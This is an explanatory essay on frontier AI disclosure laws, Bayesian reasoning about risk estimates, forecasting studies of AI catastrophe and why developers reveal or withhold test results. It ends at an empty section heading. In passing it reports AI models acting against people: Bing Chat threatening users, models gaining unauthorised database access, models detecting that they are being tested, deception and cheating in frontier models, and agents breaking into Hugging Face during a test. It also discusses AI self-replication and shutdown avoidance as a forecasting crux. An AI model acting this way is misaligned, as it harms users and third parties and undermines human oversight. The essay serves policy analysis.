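# Using Frontier AI Regulation to Produce Public Information about Risk, and the Limits of Disclosure

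## Why governments use regulation to learn about frontier AI risks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies train them, and each knows things about its own models that no government, customer or outside researcher can observe. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have passed laws meant largely to make these companies disclose some of that knowledge. The laws leave companies mostly free to build and release what they like, but require them to document how they handle severe risks, publish much of that documentation, report serious incidents to officials and, in Illinois from 2028, let an independent auditor check their claims.

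Governments have long used regulation to inform the public, for example by requiring food makers to list ingredients and listed companies to publish audited accounts. Frontier AI is unusual in how little outsiders can find out for themselves. When legislatures first regulated food labels, any competent chemist could already analyse a tin of meat. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission, and after release most can test only the version on sale, with its safeguards on.

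### What only the developer can see

AI developers know relevant facts about their models that governments and the public cannot observe, which economists call an information asymmetry. A developer has the results of all its evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, including tests it dropped or repeated under other settings. It can see from its logs what people ask of the model once it is on sale and how often somebody gets past a safeguard. Its engineers know which safeguards failed in testing. The company also knows about its internal use of a model, for writing code or running experiments, which may begin well before the public learns that the model exists.

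Developers publish some of this information without being legally required to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, relied on such disclosures. Anthropic had disclosed that it added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well enough on cyberattack tasks to pass an early warning threshold. But disclosure was incomplete. The report also cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored the major developers on openness. The average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for a model's effects after release. These scores were based on reports that the developers themselves submitted, so even the information they disclosed is mostly their own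 account.

Companies also choose which incidents to explain. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests why relying on companies to volunteer such information is a poor remedy. Microsoft alone would have borne the embarrassment of a report that helped every other developer and researcher in the field.

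ExxonMobil told the public that projections of global warming were speculative, while its own researchers modelled the course of warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, according to later work cited in the California Report. The California Report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Even without those motives, a regulator who depends on a company's own account cannot tell whether the company is being candid or selective.

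### The evidence dilemma

A government that wants to act on frontier AI faces the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led and 96 experts wrote. If the government acts early, on weak evidence, its rules may turn out useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, or a sudden jump in capabilities may have made it too hard to prevent.

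The dilemma is most acute for the risks that legislators fear most. Bengio's group found that scams, biased outputs and privacy violations had already caused documented harm. For biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of human control, the evidence was partial and growing, and experts looking at the same evidence estimated that serious harm was anywhere from a few months to decades away. Some of this evidence has since become stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, reports that risks once hypothetical have become documented concerns, and mentions models that exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

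A record without failures is weak evidence about how a system will behave in conditions the record doesn't cover. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch in 1986. The earlier missions provided data about launches in ordinary weather, but the tenth launch took place in unusual cold. Similarly, a year of good behavior in customer service may provide very little data about what a model would do for a determined attacker.

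A government can, however, gather information while it waits. California did this, and the case for doing so depends on a distinction between kinds of rules.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues define substantive regulation as rules that limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation as rules that limit how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. In AI, a ban on releasing any model that can help a novice make a pathogen would be substantive. A requirement to test for that ability and send an official a written report of the result would be process regulation, and the company could still release the model.

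The argument for using regulation to learn about AI risk starts from the claim that the existing evidence is lopsided. Developers disclose selectively, researchers study what their benchmarks can measure, and there is no data on harms without precedent. The companies that face regulation also employ or fund a large share of the researchers. A legislature that demands strong evidence before it passes anything will therefore systematically neglect some risks. Waiting won't fix this, because companies hold some of the missing evidence and have no duty to release it. On this view, poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

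Uncertainty about risk is a reason not to ban a model but a reason to require its registration, because a mistaken ban keeps a useful product off the market, while a mistaken registration requirement only gives a company some paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible beside the harms at stake. They list fifteen process measures that a government could adopt immediately, including model registration, third-party risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and a power for courts to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in place and five more partly in place. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety, plus two partial measures that were only proposals.

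The paper responds to two objections. The first is that fifteen duties are a heavy burden. The paper replies that the biggest developers had already promised to do the most expensive items voluntarily, which is a better answer for OpenAI or Google DeepMind than for a smaller firm. The second objection is that the reports will lead to later restrictions and lawsuits. The paper replies that restrictions would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that nobody should protect a democratic society from information about what it consumes. This seems right about legislatures, but it is less reassuring to a company's lawyers, who must also consider juries and may advise the engineers to write less down.

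The two kinds of rules also overlap more than their definitions suggest. California's statute, for example, makes a company publish its own safety limits and penalises the company for breaking them. Legislators don't choose the limits, but the law still affects what the company may release.

### The demand for strong evidence

Casper and colleagues were responding to Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), among others. These seventeen academics wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in September 2024, during a public fight over a Californian bill called SB 1047. They mainly argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

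The seventeen-author paper supports process rules more than the dispute suggests. It favours transparency requirements for advanced models, suggests a registry and asks for reports of adverse events after release, all of which also appear in the list of fifteen. But it never defines "highly committal", and Casper and colleagues complain that its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. They fear that industries seeking delay will use this wording to keep asking for more studies, as tobacco and oil companies did for decades. They also criticise the paper for omitting five authors' company ties.

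The sharpest practical disagreement is over the computing-power thresholds that determine which models a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that the thresholds chosen by the EU and the Biden administration lacked solid evidence, and they called for more rigorous studies of the criteria. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for danger but defend such thresholds for process rules, such as reporting requirements, where a misplaced threshold means that a company files an unnecessary report. On that reasoning, governments can set thresholds before the studies are done.

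During 2025 the two sides moved closer. In July all seventeen, joined by three people who had worked on the California study, recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to governments and especially to the public. They conceded that appeals to evidence had at times been used to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels, and this time they listed their ties to companies. Both sides now hold that policy should generate evidence as well as use it. They have not settled how much proof a ban or a licensing rule would need, and neither side has named a finding that would be enough.

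### Trust but verify

The California Report, published in June 2025, proposes a policy design under the motto "trust but verify". Because developers hold most of the expertise and nearly all the data, the state would let them devise their own safety practices but require them to publish what they do. Verification would come through channels that the companies do not control: outside evaluators with legal protection for good-faith testing, employees who can report problems without retaliation, and a system for reporting harms after release. The report calls for both trust and verification because tobacco companies managed to distort public understanding even though evidence was available.

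The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also counts simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This answers the objection to SB 1047 that nobody had yet observed the catastrophes it was meant to prevent, although the report took no position on any bill.

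Analysts disagree about how much verification California's law, SB 53, provides. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe it as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counters that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, tips from insiders and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The drafting history supports the critics. Legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by CSIS, a Washington think tank. New York's legislators dropped a similar clause after fierce opposition. Even Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who regard SB 53 as a critical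 first step, want California to build up its capacity for evaluation.

### From SB 1047 to the present laws

SB 1047 combined both kinds of rule. It would have required risk assessments and audits, but it would also have banned developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but he agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he commissioned the expert study. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, dropped the release ban and the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Americans for Responsible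 Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

Other states followed. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Its duties begin in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its main duties start in 2028. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

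CSIS concludes from this sequence that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those that became law match what leading companies already do. This overlap makes the laws easier to pass, but it also means they will probably produce less new information from those companies than from ones that had published little.

The American laws reach few companies. California covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (arithmetic steps) and imposes the fullest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a single incident of specified kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models individually.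 EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Any fixed computing threshold becomes outdated because, as the California Report notes, developers need less and less computing to reach a given level of performance.

All these regimes rely mainly on two documents. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A model report describes a single model's capabilities, risk tests and safeguards. The main duties are below, grouped by who receives the information.

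| Law | Published | Sent to officials | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; model report | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Optional; the company discloses whether it used outside evaluators | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; model report | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Optional, as in California | No | January 2027 |
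| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Required | Yes | 2028 (main duties) |
| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | Not mandatory under the Act; the voluntary Code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

Most of the information the EU collects from companies goes to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can see material that companies would never publish. California makes more public, though companies can redact it. Journalists and engineers at rival companies therefore learn more from the Californian documents, while European officials may learn more than either group.

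### Congress and the state laws

Every American duty in the table rests on state law. Congress can override state law, a power called preemption, but has not yet done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

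Although an order of this kind cannot repeal a state statute, political pressure can stop a bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

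The federal government has gathered information with developers' consent. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, the White House considered mandatory review before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme instead, according to CSIS, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has testing agreements with five developers. This information depends on each company's continued willingness to provide it.

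The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "substantive" is awkward here because Casper and colleagues classify these same duties as process.

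Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Industry still wants a single standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state rules burden small firms most, while Fiefia objected to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

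Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Under a federal floor, someone must also decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. That will be hard when a state requires audits, as Illinois does, but gives companies more time than the federal law does to report an incident.

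## How new information changes risk estimates, and why disagreement can survive it

Disclosure reduces risk only if it changes what somebody believes about a model and the new belief changes what somebody does. Probability theory describes both steps precisely and explains how two reasonable people can read the same test result and still disagree, as forecasters did in a 2023 experiment on AI risk.

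### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The starting probability is the prior, and the revised one is the posterior. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The bar means "given". P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, which equals P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The developer runs a test that detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability, and the test would miss 30 of them. It would correctly clear 665 of the other 700. So 30 of the 695 models with clean results would have the capability, and if the new model's test comes back clean, the official's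 estimate should fall from 30% to about 4.3%.

Now suppose the test catches only half of the real cases. It would miss 150 dangerous models, so 150 of the 815 clean results would be wrong. The estimate should then fall only to about 18.4%. A developer could publish the same sentence, "we found no dangerous capability", after either test. A reader who doesn't know how often the test misses dangerous models can't tell which estimate to adopt. Real tests do miss capabilities, for example when a model detects that it is being tested.

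### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. It equals the expected loss from the best choice made without the information, minus the expected loss from choosing after learning it.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that if the model has the capability, a loss of 100 will follow unless someone buys a safeguard that costs 10. The safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the capability is above 10%. At 30%, with no test, the official should buy it, because the average loss without it would be 30.

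| | Test catches 90% of real cases | Test catches 50% of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result | 69.5% | 81.5% |
| Probability of the capability after a clean result | 4.3% | 18.4% |
| Probability of the capability after an alarm | 88.5% | 81.1% |
| Best choice after a clean result | Skip the safeguard | Buy the safeguard |
| Expected cost with the test | 6.05 | 10 |
| Value of the test | 3.95 | 0 |

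With the better test, the official buys the safeguard only after an alarm, which costs 3.05 on average. She skips it after a clean result. The overall chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 3%, which adds an expected loss of 3. The total is 6.05 instead of 10, so the test is worth about 3.95. The weaker test changes her estimate of the risk but is worth nothing to her, because even after a clean result the risk is 18.4%, still above the 10% level at which she buys the safeguard. With these numbers, a test must catch about 75% of real cases before a clean result can change what she does.

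The calculation also assumes that the official can act on the results. An official with no power to require the safeguard gains nothing from either test, which is one argument for rules that tie findings to action.

### How the same result can leave people apart

Bayes' rule has a second form that makes disagreement easier to see. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies them:

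posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)

An alarm from the better test multiplies anyone's odds by 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. Suppose a second official started at 1% and trusts the test as much as the first does. After an alarm, the first official goes from 30% to 88.5% and the second from 1% to 15.4%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 29 percentage points to 73, although neither has made a mistake. A second, independent alarm would take them to about 99% and 77%. Enough strong evidence would eventually bring them together, but nobody can run a series of independent trials of a global catastrophe.

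People who start with the same risk estimate can also disagree about what the evidence means. If two officials both estimate the risk at 30%, but one thinks the test catches 90% of cases and the other thinks it catches 50%, a clean result lowers their estimates to 4.3% and 18.4%. With those estimates, the first official would skip the safeguard and the second would buy it.

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people who share the same priors must reach the same estimate once each one's estimate and rationality are common knowledge. Disagreement can last because these conditions may not hold. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

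A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that is known to have a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a decision-maker may want to know both numbers. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper version of the problem, in which analysts have never thought of many possible harms. A person can apply Bayes' rule only to possibilities that somebody has listed, so a test for known dangers gives little information about the rest.

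### An experiment in changing minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that paired specialists with "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed its estimates much after four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

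Some readers of the early results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent long enough with the arguments, so the institute ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents must state each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

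The researchers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%. For eight weeks the two groups debated online and in one-to-one video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

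They were estimating the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even that small change came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response from governments and the public.

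The two sides probably didn't disagree mainly because they misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either, since the medians were still 32% and 1% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

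Adversarial collaborations often leave people's beliefs roughly where they were. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account of the AI study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*, with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

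### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of about 250 ideas into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers then developed the most promising ideas into four more rigorous questions, and participants spent about an hour on each.

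Bayes' rule limits how much people can expect a crux to change their estimates. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who expects to be more worried next year should therefore already be more worried today. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will rise above 1%. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to close most of a large disagreement between two groups, they would already disagree less.

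The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Their published figures match a standard measure from information theory, in which the uncertainty in a probability p is:

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A question's score is the average amount by which its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which was enough to rank among the concerned group's better questions. The best question for the typical participant would remove about 5% of uncertainty in the concerned group and about 10% among the sceptics.

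Rosenberg and colleagues also call this score "value of information", but it measures changes in belief and involves no decision. In the invented example, the weaker test would remove about a fifth of the official's uncertainty, more than twice what the best crux would remove for the typical sceptic. The official would still buy the same safeguard.

A separate score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people's risk estimates would be after learning the answer to a question. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, calculated how far apart the pair would be after a yes and after a no, and weighted the two results by how likely the pair thought each answer was.

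One of the best questions on this measure was whether METR (a non-profit, then called ARC Evals, that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when running "in the wild". For the median pair, the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

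The group medians show why the disagreement would shrink so little. Sceptics gave the finding a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group already thought the finding fairly likely, at 25%, so it would barely change their estimate. If 2030 passed without it, their estimate would drop by about two percentage points. Much of the expected agreement would therefore come from testers looking for these abilities for several years and not finding them.

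These numbers come from a very small and unusual sample. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, and found the concerned group through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The rankings of most questions were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The answers could also change a lot with the format. When asked to suppose that two escalating AI disasters had occurred, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% when answering in ten minutes, but at 17% in the hour-long version. Nobody gave forecasts for several cruxes coming true together, so the study can't show how much that would change the sceptics' estimates.

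### Different cruxes, horizons and standards of proof

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The sceptics were more interested in whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI systems would seek power. The table gives group medians for some of the questions, all about events by 2030. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row aren't exactly consistent with each other.

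| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
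| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would almost remove the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views at all. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that there is new evidence. It also means that a disclosed fact may have to persuade a few respected people in each group before it persuades the rest.

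The median member of either group did not consider a law requiring tests before deployment informative about the risk. Some participants may have thought that such a law would make AI safer, but that its passage would suggest AI had become more dangerous. Both groups did consider the results of the tests informative.

The two groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, mass death or lasting misery, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Information about a model released this year can do little to settle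 a disagreement over whether the danger is two decades or four centuries away.

Finally, the groups trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned participants gave weight to chains of theoretical reasoning, such as the claim that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. The sceptics doubted that anyone could forecast this way and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. But they said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views, which is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants disclosure to settle the argument. Some demonstrations had arrived by 2026, so we can check whether the sceptics' views changed as they said they would.

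### Whether the events of 2026 moved anyone

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. These events resemble what the sceptics had asked for, but the crux requires a tester to find all three abilities.

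The main surveys published in 2026 can't show whether the breach changed minds, because they ended before it happened. The closest is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June.

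In that wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The two groups also agree about the pace of AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

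Agreement on these questions doesn't show that the sceptics have accepted the concerned group's view of extinction. In 2023 both groups already expected powerful AI this century, yet they differed about two-hundredfold on existential catastrophe. The panel's experts also consider such a catastrophe unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Domain experts in the 2022 tournament had said 5% by 2050, but they were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Medians also hide much disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty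 made up the rest.

A larger survey did find growing concern, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before the incidents. The research group AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median estimate of 10% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and people at frontier companies were probably under-represented.

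Some surveys look more alarming because they count more things as catastrophes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. An expert could consistently accept both that estimate and a 0.3% chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

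After July the evidence consists mainly of individual statements. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers named in the concerned group's best crux, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This doesn't suggest that he is about to halve his estimate. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, calling a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. Both men were worried before the summer, so testing the 2023 result would require looking for a change among people who were not. A later wave of the panel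 could detect one. The institute has also launched a dashboard on which AI models continuously forecast catastrophic risks. It may react to incidents within days, but it can't show whether human sceptics have changed their estimates.

### Agreeing about risk and agreeing about policy

People who disagree about a risk can still favour the same response. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". In the invented example, both officials would buy the safeguard, even though their estimates after an alarm were 88.5% and 15.4%.

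People can also agree about the risk and disagree about the response. A safeguard is worth its cost when:

probability of the harm × share of the loss it prevents × size of the loss > cost of the safeguard

An official who estimates the risk at 18.4% and thinks the safeguard would prevent the whole loss should buy it. A colleague with the same estimate who thinks it would prevent only half the loss should refuse, because his threshold is 20%. Others may weigh the costs differently or disagree about who should have to prove their case. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that many machine-learning researchers assume by default that AI will go well, though they don't firmly believe it, and see no need to change course unless the evidence is overwhelming. Someone with that attitude could accept an estimate of 10% risk and still oppose a rule.

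Support for a policy is a poor guide to beliefs about risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of them may think catastrophe is likely, while others may think it is unlikely but see little harm in delay.

AI as Normal Technology's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* rejects any use of these probabilities in policy. It argues that, unlike most forecasts officials see, they don't come from a validated model, and that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. This objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions, which may be justified if the risk is 20% but not if it is 1%. It is weaker against collecting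 information, because a good test can be worth running even when people disagree enormously about the prior. In the invented example, the better test could change the decision of anyone whose initial estimate is between about 0.6% and 51%, while the weaker test could do so only between about 1.1% and 17%.

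## Why developers reveal or withhold what they know

Officials can't act on test results they haven't seen, and unless a law requires disclosure, the developer decides whether they see them. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, and their first models predicted that companies would reveal nearly everything even without a law. That prediction fails for frontier AI, and the reasons help explain what a disclosure law has to do.

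### The unravelling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that economists now call unravelling. Suppose five developers sell models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free, but can't fake it. Customers know the range of scores and pay $1 million for each point they expect a model to have.

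If nobody discloses, customers assume that each of the five developers has the average safety score of 50. The two safest developers can charge more by publishing their scores, so they do. Customers then realise that the remaining three average only 30, which gives the safest of them a reason to publish too.

| Developers still silent | Score customers expect from them | Who gains by disclosing |
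|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers correctly infer its score. If the world worked like this, a disclosure law would add nothing.

Buyers don't always treat missing information as a bad sign, even when shopping for groceries. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios examined salad dressings sold before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, the low-fat dressings carried labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. Afterwards, the fattiest dressings lost market share. If customers had already treated a missing label as a sign of high fat, they would have learned little from the new labels.

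### Why silence survives in frontier AI

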